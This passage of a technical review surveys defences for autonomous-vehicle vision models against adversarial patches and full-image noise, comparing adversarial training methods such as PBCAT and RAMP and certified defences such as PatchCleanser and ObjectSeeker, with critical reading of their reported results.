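Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, can recognise new patches without retraining. *Don't Lag, RAG* (Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stores known patches and parts of attacked images in a database. The system divides a new image into a grid, turns each cell into a list of features and searches the database for similar entries. It then gives the closest matches as examples to a vision-language model, which classifies the new image as attacked or not.

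Accuracy depends mostly on the examples. On 400 images, half of them with a patch, the commercial model Gemini 2.0 reached 98% accuracy with examples of both patches and attacked images, while a prompt with only an instruction reached 58%. The best openly available model reached 95%. On APRICOT, a set of 873 photographs of printed patches, Gemini reached 94% to 98% with four examples.

Because the system depends on examples, it is unclear how well it handles new patches. Adding a new patch to the database is easy, but someone must discover it first. Kazoom and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a representative database, but they do not report a separate test with patch designs missing from it. The 58% result suggests what might happen if the search found nothing useful. Kazoom and colleagues also tested no adaptive attack, although they found that the system can miss a patch that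 blends into a noisy background.

The method handles only patches, and it takes about two seconds per image. At 30 frames a second, about 60 new frames would arrive before it finished, so it is better suited to checking stored footage than to warning a moving car.

### Reading noise from responses to text

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, deal with the opposite case, full-image changes without patches. They use models of the CLIP type, which turn images and phrases into lists of numbers that point in similar directions when image and phrase match. Their attack detector measures how strongly an image matches 70 general phrases about subjects such as animals, vehicles, people and food. If z is the image's list and tᵢ the list for phrase i, both scaled to length 1, the response to that phrase is:

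sᵢ = tᵢ · z

The idea is that noise designed to change one answer will also disturb the wider pattern of responses. The attack detector summarises this pattern in 43 numbers, which describe, for example, how much related phrases disagree and how far the responses are from those of clean images. It also makes three slightly altered copies of the image, using changes such as a small shift or a mild blur, and measures how much the responses change:

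Δ = (1/3) · Σ ‖s(x) − s(a(x))‖

Here a(x) is an altered copy of image x, and the sum runs over all three copies. A clean image should give similar responses for each copy, while an attack tuned to exact pixel values may be less stable. The stability measures helped more than any other addition. In one test with PGD, the basic summary of the responses caught 74% of attacked images at a false positive rate of 5%. Adding stability raised this to 88%, and the full set of 43 numbers reached 93%.

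Vashagh and Razavi-Far then trained the attack detector on PGD alone and tested it on four other attacks. The AUC stayed between 0.90 and 0.998, depending on the attack, the dataset and the CLIP model. Two of the four, momentum FGSM and AutoAttack, are similar to PGD because they use the same kind of bound. The attack least like PGD warps the image instead of adding noise, and the AUC for it ranged from 0.90 to 0.97. These results are better evidence of generalisation than the AD² tests, but they do not cover patches.

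Attacks that took the detector into account were much more successful, lowering its average AUC to 0.79 on one dataset and 0.84 on another. The four older methods in the same comparison did worse, at 0.65 to 0.75. If the scores of clean and attacked images followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.79 would catch only about 12% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

The full method takes about 30 ms per image on an A100, a powerful data-centre graphics card, because the CLIP model has to process the original and all three copies. This is nearly the whole interval between frames at 30 frames a second. Leaving out the copies cuts the time to 13 ms but also removes the stability measures. The test datasets contain small images of single objects, not traffic scenes. In a traffic scene, a disturbance around one distant pedestrian might barely affect the response to the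 whole image.

The tests also gave the attack detector an advantage it might not have in a car. The attacks targeted the same CLIP model that the attack detector used, so any successful attack had already changed CLIP's responses to the image. Noise computed against a vehicle's own object detector might cause errors in that detector and leave CLIP's responses almost unchanged.

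## Training one model against both attacks

The attack detectors described so far can warn a vehicle, but they don't correct its perception errors. Adversarial training tries to prevent those errors by training the perception model on attacked images. Developers recompute the attacks against the model's current weights, so the examples stay difficult as the model improves. Retraining on stored attack images, as in the YOLOv8 stop-sign tests, doesn't update the attacks as the model changes.

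### One objective, extended to several attacks

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss L on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest loss after an attacker has done the most harm possible:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here f is the model with weights θ, x is an image, y is its correct label and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. E is the average over the training images. For full-image noise, S contains every change within the bound ε, and PGD finds an approximate maximum. Each round of PGD takes one forward and one backward pass, so a training step with a ten-round attack takes about eleven times as much computation.

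Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, extended this objective to several attacks in two ways. Let Lₖ be the highest loss that attack k can cause on an image, and let n be the number of attacks:

worst attack: min over θ of E[ max over k of Lₖ ]

average: min over θ of E[ (L₁ + … + Lₙ) / n ]

Suppose noise can raise the loss on a picture of a stop sign to 0.4 and a patch can raise it to 2.0. Training on the worst attack uses only the patched picture, with a loss of 2.0, while training on the average uses both pictures, with a mean loss of 1.2. Training on the worst attack reflects real security more closely, because an attacker will choose whichever method works. Either way, developers have to compute every attack for every image, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

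### Why two attacks can require opposite features

Tramèr and Boneh also used artificial data to study whether any model could withstand certain pairs of attacks. They compared full-image noise with ℓ₁ attacks, which limit the sum of the sizes of all changes. An ℓ₁ attacker can make small changes to many features or one large change to a single feature.

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each equal to y·η plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The shift η is α/√d for some constant α. When d is large, a single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the sum of all d weak features predicts it well.

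For example, if p₀ = 95%, d = 10,000 and α = 2, then η is 0.02, and the sum of the weak features averages 200 for one class and −200 for the other, with a standard deviation of 100. For these values, the table shows how often two simple classifiers are right with no attack, with noise of up to 2η = 0.04 on every feature, and with an ℓ₁ attack that can make changes totalling up to 2.

| Classifier | No attack | Noise | ℓ₁ attack |
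|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Uses only the sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

Noise of 0.04 cannot turn x₀ from 1 to −1, but it can move the sum of the weak features by 400, enough to swap the two classes. The ℓ₁ attack can flip x₀, but it can move the sum by no more than 2. Each classifier therefore resists one attack by relying on features that the other attack can reverse.

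Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for attacks of these sizes, every possible classifier has an error rate of at least 50% averaged over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer. This is because the attacks can make examples of opposite classes statistically identical. Noise can give an example of class +1 the weak features of class −1 without changing its strong feature. An ℓ₁ attack can give an example of class −1 the strong feature of class +1 without changing its weak features. A classifier that labels one of the results correctly therefore mislabels the other.

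The paper proves a similar result for noise combined with small rotations and shifts of the image. If the attacker can move x₀ to any of N positions, the average error is at least 50% minus a term proportional to 1/√N.

### Whether the theorem covers patches

The theorems cover full-image noise, ℓ₁ attacks, and rotations with shifts, but not patches. In the artificial task, however, a patch that covered x₀ would do the same damage as the ℓ₁ attack, because the argument requires changing only one feature. The impossibility result would then hold for patches too.

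But it also depends on there being only one strong feature. Suppose there were three independent ones, each right 95% of the time, and the classifier took a majority vote. If an attacker could flip any one of them, the classifier would still be correct whenever all three were right, which is 85.7% of the time. Under noise it would be correct 99.3% of the time, so a single classifier would withstand both attacks reasonably well.

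A stop sign is closer to this second case, since its shape, colour and lettering extend over many pixels and a small sticker cannot cover them all. A distant pedestrian a few pixels wide may be closer to the first. The theorem therefore explains how defending against noise could conflict with defending against patches, but it does not show that this happens with road images. Tramèr and Boneh caution that distributions like theirs are much simpler than real data.

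### The trade-off on real images

Their experiments show a milder conflict. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they trained models against noise of 4/255 and ℓ₁ attacks with a total change of 2000/255, or about 7.8. In the middle column of the next table, an image counts as correct only if the model withstands both attacks on it.

| Training | Correct under both attacks | Average of the two accuracies |
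|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 16.4% | 44.9% |
| ℓ₁ attacks only | 53.1% | 60.0% |
| Average of both | 59.4% | 62.5% |
| Worst of both | 61.1% | 64.1% |
| Best possible without a trade-off | 66.2% | 68.6% |

The last row comes from the specialists, which scored 71.0% under noise and 66.2% under ℓ₁ attacks. Models trained on both attacks beat either specialist overall but scored about five points below what the two specialists could achieve if each faced only its own attack. These models classified all their training images correctly, so the shortfall appeared only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the models may have memorised examples because they could not learn features that withstood both attacks.

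These ℓ₁ attacks are also much weaker than a patch. If a patch of 8×8 pixels changes each of its 192 colour values by 0.5, the total change is 96, about twelve times the limit in this experiment.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, training against three kinds of noise failed more badly. The combined model was right only about half the time, partly because training had masked its gradients. Most pixels in MNIST are black, and the model learned to ignore any value below a threshold. A small change to a black pixel then had no effect on the loss, so the gradient was zero and PGD had no direction to follow. Attacks that do not use gradients found larger changes that crossed the threshold. A model trained on several attacks can therefore seem robust when tested with PGD but still be vulnerable to other attacks.

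Tramèr and Boneh also tested an attacker who combines two methods. A CIFAR10 model trained against noise and rotations classified 65.7% of images correctly when the attacker had to choose one method for each image. Accuracy fell to 56.0% when the attacker could combine a smaller rotation with weaker noise. An attacker could likewise add noise to a vehicle's camera feed that already shows a doctored sign, so passing separate tests on patches and noise would not be enough.

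### What later training recovered

In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) tried to narrow the gap between specialist and combined models. They trained against noise, ℓ₁ attacks and ℓ₂ attacks (which limit the Euclidean length of the change). They mainly measured union accuracy, the share of images a model gets right under all three.

RAMP concentrates on the two attacks that conflict most, usually noise and ℓ₁. It trains on the worse of the two and adds a penalty when the model's predictions for them differ:

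L = L_max + λ · L_KL

L_max is the loss under the worse attack. L_KL measures how much the model's predicted probabilities differ between the two attacks, counting only images the model already gets right under the attack it learned to resist first. This penalty discourages the model from losing its resistance to that attack while it learns to resist the new one.

To protect clean accuracy, RAMP also trains one copy of the model on clean images and another on attacked images in each pass through the data. It then compares the changes in their weights layer by layer. If the clean change gₙ points in a similar direction to the adversarial change gₐ, RAMP keeps part of it:

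new weights = old weights + ½ · cos(gₙ, gₐ) · gₙ + ½ · gₐ

If the cosine is zero or negative, the middle term disappears for that layer.

On CIFAR10 with noise of 8/255, a ResNet-18 reached a union accuracy of 40.1% when trained on the average attack, 44.0% when trained on the worst attack, and 44.6% with RAMP. The spread between runs was about 0.6 points, so RAMP's lead over worst-attack training is too small to be certain. The gains were larger when RAMP fine-tuned an existing robust model. On ImageNet, one transformer reached a union accuracy of 29.1% with RAMP and 23.4% with E-AT, a method that needs less compute because it picks one attack at random. RAMP's clean accuracy was 66.0%, 2.4 points lower than E-AT's.

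There may be little accuracy left to gain on the smaller task. Jiang and Singh also trained a ResNet-18 on noise alone, and its accuracy under noise was 47.4%. Union accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under noise, so if 47.4% is near the limit for such a model, RAMP's union accuracy is within about three points of that limit.

None of these three attacks is a patch. The closest test to a patch attack used one that changes only a few pixels, but by any amount. A larger CIFAR10 model trained with RAMP got 55.5% of those images right, the same as a model trained on noise alone. A model trained only on ℓ₁ attacks got 79.0%. This was not a patch test, because the changed pixels need not form a connected area, but the result gives little reason to expect RAMP's protection to extend to patches.

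### Training on patches alone

In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) trained image classifiers on patches but not full-image noise. Half of each training batch was clean and half had patches. The attack optimised the patch's position as well as its contents. After each update it tried moving the patch a few pixels up, down, left or right, and kept the move that raised the loss most.

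Rao and colleagues' patch training did not reduce clean accuracy. With the full position search, the error on clean CIFAR10 images fell from 9.7% to 8.8%, and on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, it stayed at 2.7%. One reason may be that they kept the patches away from the central 10×10 pixels, where the main object usually is, so the model could keep using the same features it would use without an attack. A sticker in the middle of a road sign would be harder to defend against.

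The error rate depended heavily on how long the attack ran. On CIFAR10, a model trained on randomly placed patches misclassified 18.1% of patched images after 100 rounds of optimisation and 57.2% after 1,000. The ordinary model misclassified 99.8% after 100 rounds, so the training helped, but a test of only 100 rounds would have made the protection look much stronger than it was.

Patch training takes more computation for object detection because one street scene may contain many targets. With ten objects in a scene, ten rounds per patch and four candidate moves per round, a method like this one would need 10 × 10 × (1 + 4) = 500 passes through the model for a single training step.

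### How PBCAT combines patches with noise

*PBCAT* (2025), by Li, Zhu and colleagues, presents a way to train an object detector on patches and full-image noise at the same time with less computation. The name stands for patch-based composite adversarial training.

For each training image, PBCAT goes through the labelled objects and gives each one a 50% chance of receiving a patch. It picks a random position near the middle of the object's box. If patches always appeared in the same place, the object detector could learn to find the box by looking for the patch. The patch is a square whose side s depends on the width w and height h of the box:

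s = (√2/5) · √(w² + h²)

For a box of 100×100 pixels, s is 40 pixels. PBCAT divides the 40×40 square into an 8×8 grid of 64 sub-patches, each 5×5 pixels. It then computes the gradient of the loss for the whole image, averages its size within each sub-patch, and keeps the 32 sub-patches with the largest averages, where a change would harm the model most. These cover 8% of the box.

PBCAT then changes the selected sub-patches by up to 64/255 and adds noise of up to 4/255 to the entire image:

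x′ = x + M ⊙ δₚ + δ_g

M marks the selected sub-patches, δₚ is the patch and δ_g is the noise. The limit of 64/255 is only a quarter of the range available to a real patch. The team found that training broke down when strong changes covered too much of an object, probably because too little of the object remained visible.

Finally, PBCAT saves time with a shortcut called free adversarial training. The backward pass that computes how to adjust the model's weights can also compute how the loss depends on each pixel, so PBCAT uses one pass to update the weights, the patches and the noise. It repeats this eight times on each batch of images, carrying over the patches and noise each time, instead of running a full PGD attack before every update.

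Training Faster R-CNN on eight graphics cards took 34 hours with noise alone and 44 hours with PBCAT. The time rose from 26 to 38 hours for FCOS and from 32 to 48 hours for DN-DETR, two other object detectors. These increases range from 29% to 50%, though the paper calls them slight. PBCAT adds work only during training, so the finished model runs as fast as before.

Unlike the worst-attack and average versions, PBCAT's objective puts both attacks in the same image at full strength, so it prepares the model for an attacker who combines them. In principle this also covers either attack alone, because the combined attacker could leave out the patch or the noise. But using one shared gradient per update only roughly approximates the strongest attack.

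### Results against patches and adversarial clothing

Li, Zhu and colleagues trained on COCO and tested mainly on detecting people. AdvPatch is a patch designed to hide a person. AdvTexture and AdvCaT are patterns that cover most of a person's clothing, and AdvCaT looks like camouflage. The attackers knew each defence. The table gives AP50 in per cent for Faster R-CNN with some of the defences.

| Defence | Clean photographs | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
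|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| LGS | 95.9 | 24.1 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| NAPGuard | 96.1 | 47.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| FNC (limits unusually large features) | 96.8 | 53.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| SAC | 96.2 | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| MTD (noise training, ordinary backbone) | 92.3 | 54.6 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
| AdvOD (noise training, robust backbone) | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
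| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT scored highest against all three attacks and lost 0.8 points on clean photographs. Patch removers such as SAC and Jedi helped against AdvPatch but were almost useless against adversarial clothing, which has no small, distinct region to erase.

AdvOD, the noise-trained model from the earlier backbone study by Li, Chen and Hu, was not trained on patches, but it still raised AP50 under AdvPatch from 37.3% to 56.1%. Against the two clothing patterns, AdvOD outperformed every defence that does not use adversarial training. SAC and Jedi scored higher against AdvPatch, though, which contradicts the paper's statement that noise training outperformed all such defences.

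Patches made on an undefended Faster R-CNN did little harm to the version trained with PBCAT. One such attack left AP50 at 90.9%, and a natural-looking patch left it at 86.3%. Patches designed on the defended model itself did more harm than patches transferred from the team's other defended models. This suggests that PBCAT did not merely hide its gradients, as the MNIST model did, because transferred patches might well have worked better if it had.

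The benefit varied by detector. On FCOS, noise training alone lowered AP50 under AdvPatch from 53.9% to 29.9%. PBCAT reached 58.0%, only about four points above the undefended model. On DN-DETR, PBCAT raised AP50 under AdvPatch from 2.4% to 56.3%, but its AP50 under AdvTexture was only 16.8%. The team did not test YOLO models, which lack the publicly available noise-trained backbones that the method needs.

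### What the added noise contributes

The team also trained versions of Faster R-CNN with parts of PBCAT missing. These are the AP50 scores, in per cent:

| Training images contain | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square patches | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patches and full-image noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Sub-patches chosen by gradient and full-image noise | 77.6 | 63.3 | 56.4 |

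A model trained only on patches scored 35.4% AP50 under AdvPatch, and adding noise to the training raised this to 72.8%. The patch-only score is surprisingly low, slightly below the undefended model's 37.3%. The patch-only model had probably learned to handle its own training patches, which were limited to a quarter of the pixel range, without learning much that carried over to AdvPatch.

More than half of the 37-point gain may come from noise training alone, because AdvOD reached 56.1% without any patches. Combining noise and patches still added nearly 17 points to AdvOD's score. Against the two clothing patterns, however, adding plain square patches seems to have lowered the scores. AdvOD scored 30.5% and 39.6%, compared with 24.9% and 19.5% in the middle row. Selecting sub-patches by gradient more than reversed that loss.

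The results depend heavily on how many sub-patches the method keeps and how it chooses them. Keeping 50% by gradient, the team's choice, gave an AP50 of 77.6% under AdvPatch, compared with 51.3% for keeping 30% and 63.0% for keeping 70%. Choosing half at random gave 59.0%. The team compared these settings on the same attacks it used for the main results and does not report the variation between training runs, so the final scores may be somewhat optimistic. The full method's score against AdvTexture is 63.3% in this comparison but 60.2% in the main table, and the team does not explain the difference.

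### Why PBCAT does not refute the theorem

Training on noise made the model better at withstanding patches, raising its score from 35.4% to 72.8%. This is consistent with Tramèr and Boneh's theorem about attacks that require opposite features, because the theorem limits performance across both attacks and the 72.8% measures performance only against patches. Under the theorem, a model could gain 37 points against patches and lose as many against noise. To test for a trade-off, researchers would have to measure PBCAT under noise too, and compare it with models trained against each attack alone.

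PBCAT's patch-only model also defended poorly against patches, so beating it does not show that the two goals are compatible. Tramèr and Boneh, by contrast, found their combined models weaker than specialists that did well on the attack they had trained for. A better patch specialist might score above 77.6%, which would show that training against noise as well weakens the defense against patches.

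The data also differ, because a photograph of a person contains many useful features outside the patch and so does not meet the theorem's assumption of a single strong feature. PBCAT's results suggest that noise and patch training can help each other on such images, at least when the training patches are fairly weak. They also hint at a conflict, since noise training made FCOS more vulnerable to AdvPatch and plain patch training made Faster R-CNN less resistant to adversarial clothing.

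### The missing noise test

Neither the main tables nor the appendix of *PBCAT* includes an attack with full-image noise. The method probably gives some protection, because its backbone was already trained against noise and every training image contained noise of up to 4/255. But training on patches could have weakened that protection, and the noise used against the driving planners, at 8/255, is twice the maximum used in training. A PGD test on PBCAT and AdvOD at both strengths would show how much training on patches reduces noise resistance. The code is public, and the experiment would be small compared with the training.

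There is also little evidence for road scenes. On COCO, which has 80 kinds of object, small patches placed on every object reduced AP50 to 18.4% without a defence, 30.7% with AdvOD and 37.8% with PBCAT. These figures include vehicles and stop signs, but the paper doesn't score them separately. It also gives no clean score on COCO, so the 0.8-point loss is known only for photographs of people and may be larger for other objects. The physical evidence is four videos of people in adversarial clothing. Li, Zhu and colleagues say PBCAT detected the people in most frames, but they give no rate.

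### Adversarial training for end-to-end driving

*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to train a whole driving model against noise. The method, MA²T, adds adversarial noise to the camera images and to the data that pass between the model's parts. In the driving model UniAD, these parts track road users, map the road, predict movements, predict which areas will be occupied and plan a path. MA²T chooses noise that raises the sum of the parts' losses, since an attack on one part alone might have little effect on the planned path.

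MA²T also adjusts each part's weight in that sum. Every 100 batches, it compares each part's latest loss with its previous one. A part whose loss is falling more slowly than the others gets more weight in the next stretch of training, so the easier tasks do not dominate.

The team used nuScenes, a set of recorded drives, to measure the average distance in metres between the planned and recorded paths over the next three seconds. AutoAttack in the table is a stronger combination of attacks. The attacker had access to the weights of all three versions of each model.

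| Driving model and training | Clean | PGD noise | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, ordinary | 1.08 m | 2.43 m | 2.55 m |
| UniAD, noise on images only | 1.46 m | 2.00 m | 2.31 m |
| UniAD, MA²T | 1.28 m | 1.72 m | 1.78 m |
| VAD, ordinary | 0.73 m | 0.93 m | 1.35 m |
| VAD, noise on images only | 1.26 m | 1.31 m | 1.42 m |
| VAD, MA²T | 1.08 m | 0.89 m | 1.24 m |

MA²T cut UniAD's error under PGD by 0.71 m but raised its error on clean images by 0.20 m. For VAD, it raised the clean error by 0.35 m and cut the error under attack by at most 0.11 m. Cars are rarely attacked, so VAD trained this way would usually drive less accurately and gain very little protection.

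The VAD figures also need checking. With MA²T, the error was lower under PGD (0.89 m) than on clean images (1.08 m), even though PGD is meant to increase the error. Zhang and colleagues also claim a 0.58 m improvement for VAD, but their table shows no such difference between the ordinary and MA²T models.

MA²T sets the noise bound at 0.2 for tests and 0.8 for training images, but does not state the scale of the pixel values. If pixels ran from 0 to 1, a change of 0.8 could wipe out most of a picture, so the scale is probably different. Without knowing the scale, we cannot compare these results with those for bounds of 4/255 or 8/255. MA²T trains only on noise, and the attacks in its main tables are all forms of noise, so it adds no evidence about defending against patches.

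### Teaching a sign classifier with language

MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, avoid attacked images altogether. Their method, LAMDA, trains a traffic-sign classifier on clean images and uses descriptions of the signs as an extra teacher. A vision-language model writes sentences about each sign's shape, colours and symbols. A text encoder then turns the descriptions and the class names into lists of numbers, which stay fixed during training. The total loss has three parts:

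L = L_class + L_description + L_name

L_class is the usual classification loss. L_description rewards image features that are close to the description of the correct sign and far from the descriptions of other signs. L_name teaches the classifier which signs have similar names, so that it does not treat all wrong answers as equally wrong. The classifier needs the text only during training, so it runs at its normal speed afterward.

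The team tested four classifiers on two sets of traffic signs, one German and one American. The attacks were shadows, patches of light and RP2, the printable sticker attack used earlier on stop signs. LAMDA improved accuracy in every case. It added up to 12.5 points against shadows and 13.2 against light, but only 1.9 to 7.9 against RP2. Even with LAMDA, the classifiers recognised only 46% to 69% of the signs under RP2. Simple filters sometimes did better. For one classifier, bit-depth reduction added 9.0 points, while LAMDA added 1.9.

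Clean accuracy rose in seven of the eight combinations and fell by 0.2 points in the other. All four classifiers reached 99.99% on the German signs, which is uniform and high enough that it is worth checking whether the test images were too similar to the training images.

In a small physical test, the team stuck two printed bars on a speed-limit sign and photographed it from four distances up to about 4.6 m, though a moving car has to read signs from much farther away. The four ordinary classifiers classified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and the LAMDA versions did so in 12.

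All the attacks in the main tests were made using other models, so an attacker with the classifier's weights could probably do more damage. MohajerAnsari and colleagues leave that test to future work. They also left adversarial training out of their comparison and did not test full-image noise. LAMDA therefore loses little accuracy on clean images but gives only modest protection against stickers transferred from other models, and no one has measured its protection against noise.

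## Defences with a mathematical guarantee

Tests of adversarial training measure a model against the attacks that researchers happened to try. A longer or better-aimed attack may still succeed, as small-step PGD did against RobustDet. A certificate removes this doubt within stated limits. It is a mathematical proof that a defended model F gives the correct label y for every image an attacker can make from a clean image x:

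F(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x)

A(x) is the set of allowed changes, such as any pattern inside one small square. The proof also covers adaptive attackers, because it does not depend on how they choose x′.

Certified accuracy is the share of labelled test images for which the proof succeeds. It is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack in the set. Accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because a stronger attack could lower it. The two figures should therefore not be compared directly.

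The guarantee covers only the images in A(x). Checking it also requires the correct label, which a car on the road does not have. Engineers may therefore know that the proof succeeds for 60% of test images, but not whether it would succeed for the frame the camera has just recorded.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing certifies a classifier against changes of limited Euclidean length. It makes many copies of the image, adds fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the label that wins the most votes. If the winning label's share of the votes is p, and p is above one half, no change shorter than R can alter the result:

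R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For a share of 99% it is 2.33, so noise of 0.5 gives a radius of 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The formula holds because an attacker's change δ only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how many votes can change. In the worst case, the winning share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). A change of length 0.5 could lower a share of 99% to 91%, and one of length 1.16 could lower it to 50%, where another label might win.

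The Euclidean length of full-image noise grows with the number of pixels, so the same radius covers much less on a large image:

| Image size | Colour values | Length of noise of 4/255 | Within a radius of 1.16? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 3,072 | 0.87 | Yes |
| 224×224 | 150,528 | 6.1 | No |
| 1280×720 | 2,764,800 | 26 | No |

On the 1280×720 driving image, a radius of 1.16 covers a uniform change of only about 0.18/255, less than a fifth of one brightness step. It doesn't cover a strong patch either, because changing all six colour values in just two pixels by 0.5 each exceeds the radius.

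More votes would not help much, because the true share has to be estimated from a sample. Even if 100,000 copies all received the same label, the radius at 99.9% confidence would be about 1.9. Extending the radius to 26 with a 99% share would take noise with a standard deviation of 11, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and no classifier could recognise a street through that much noise. The smoothed classifier may well withstand some attacks outside the radius, but the formula does not guarantee it.

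### Two rounds of masking

A patch can change pixels by any amount, so a patch certificate has to limit where the changes are instead of how large they are. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), a defence for image classifiers, does this by covering parts of the image with blank masks. Unlike the patch removers described earlier, it doesn't have to recognise a patch. It needs only a set of masks in which at least one covers the whole patch, wherever the attacker puts it.

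The defender first chooses the largest patch width p to protect against and the number of masks k along each side of the image. For an image n pixels wide, the spacing s between masks and the mask width m are:

s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ and m = p + s − 1

The brackets mean rounding up. For a 224×224 image, a 32×32 patch (2% of the area) and six masks per side, s is 33 and m is 64. This gives 36 overlapping masks of 64×64 pixels, each covering about 8% of the image.

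Suppose a patch makes a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit. PatchCleanser then works as follows:

1. It applies each of the 36 masks separately and classifies the 36 masked images. If all the labels agree, it returns that label and stops.
2. If they disagree, it takes each minority prediction in turn, keeps the mask that produced it, and adds each of the 36 masks as a second one. If all 36 results agree with the minority prediction, it returns that label. Otherwise it rejects the prediction.
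3. If every minority prediction fails, it returns the majority label from the first round.

If a mask covers the patch, the model can recognise the stop sign, and adding a second mask rarely changes its prediction. If the first mask misses the patch, some second mask will cover it and produce a different prediction.

The proof requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. With 36 masks there are 666 combinations, counting each mask paired with itself. If they all pass, PatchCleanser cannot return a wrong label at any step. The first-round predictions cannot all agree on a wrong label, because one mask removes the patch and the classifier then labels the image correctly. A wrong minority label cannot pass the second round for the same reason. If the wrong label has the majority, the mask that removes the patch produces a correct minority prediction,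 which passes its second round, so PatchCleanser returns the correct label before reaching step 3.

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser with a vision transformer labelled 83.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 84.8% for the undefended model. Its certified accuracy was 62.1% against any square patch covering 2% of the image. In a test on 500 images, certified accuracy fell from 63.2% for one square patch covering 2% of the image to 45.8% for two square patches covering 1% each. The guarantee does not hold if the real patch is larger than the defender assumed.

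The 36-mask version took 672 ms per image, in which time a camera running at 30 frames a second captures about 20 frames. Xiang and colleagues reduced this to 79 ms by using fewer masks, but fewer masks have larger gaps between them and so must be larger, and certified accuracy fell to 44.3%. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends double masking to images with several labels, still describes PatchCleanser as the state of the art for single labels.

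### What happens when every pixel changes

The argument depends on one mask removing everything the attacker altered. Full-image noise breaks that condition, because a 64×64 mask on a 224×224 image leaves 92% of the noise in place, and only a mask over the entire image would remove it all.

Full-image noise may make PatchCleanser fail without warning. If the noise makes the classifier give the same wrong label under all 36 masks in the first round, PatchCleanser returns that label without running the second round. It might still classify some noisy images correctly, but its certificate doesn't cover them, however faint the noise is.

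### Trading the guarantee for speed

PatchCleanser is slow because it runs the whole classifier on each masked copy of the image. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reduces this repeated computation by masking the network's internal features instead of the image.

In an ordinary vision transformer, every feature can draw on the whole image, so a small patch can corrupt all of them. PatchCURE limits each feature in the early layers to a small region of the image, called its receptive field. If these layers divide a 224×224 image into 49 blocks of 32×32 pixels, a 32×32 patch can touch at most four blocks, so the features from at least 45 stay clean. PatchCURE runs the early layers once and applies PatchCleanser's double masking to their output, so only the remaining layers have to run again for each mask.

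The designer chooses where to split the network. A late split is fast but reduces accuracy, because the restricted layers use less context. The table gives ImageNet results against one square patch covering 2% of the image. Every defence was timed on the same workstation graphics card. "Wide strips" are 224×32 pixels and "narrow strips" are 224×16.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
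|---|---|---|---|
| None (vision transformer) | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchCURE, wide strips, split after layer 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, narrow strips, split after layer 12 | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182.0 |
| PatchCURE, wide strips, split after layer 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| PatchCleanser, fast version | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchCleanser, strongest version | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |

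The fastest PatchCURE version is almost as fast as the undefended model, but it loses about five points of clean accuracy, and its certified accuracy is 17 points lower than PatchCleanser's. Splitting the model earlier mainly restores clean accuracy. Moving the split from layer 12 to layer 6 makes the wide-strip version more than five times slower and adds only 3.3 points of certified accuracy. Switching to narrow strips adds about as much and barely slows the model.

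It is easier to certify that a defence will detect an attack than that it will recover the correct label. When PatchCURE raised an alert on any disagreement between predictions instead of trying to recover the label, the fastest version's certified accuracy rose from 44.2% to 64.7%. But its clean accuracy fell from 78.3% to 64.7%, presumably because masks often change the predicted label of a clean image and cause a false alarm.

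### Certificates for object detectors

A classifier gives one label per image, while an object detector has to find an unknown number of objects. Two certified defences for detectors cover only patches that hide an object.

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) pairs an ordinary object detector with a second network that uses small receptive fields. The second network marks places that probably contain an object but draws no boxes. If it marks a cluster of places that none of the detector's boxes account for, DetectorGuard raises an alarm. For a certified object, the proof guarantees that DetectorGuard will either detect part of the object or raise the alarm.

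In *ObjectSeeker*, Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022) promise to detect the pedestrian without relying on an alarm. ObjectSeeker draws evenly spaced horizontal and vertical lines across the image. For each line, it hides the image on one side and runs the object detector on the other, then swaps sides. Any line that misses the patch leaves one side free of it, so the defender does not need to know the patch's size or shape in advance. If that side also shows enough of the pedestrian, the detector finds them.

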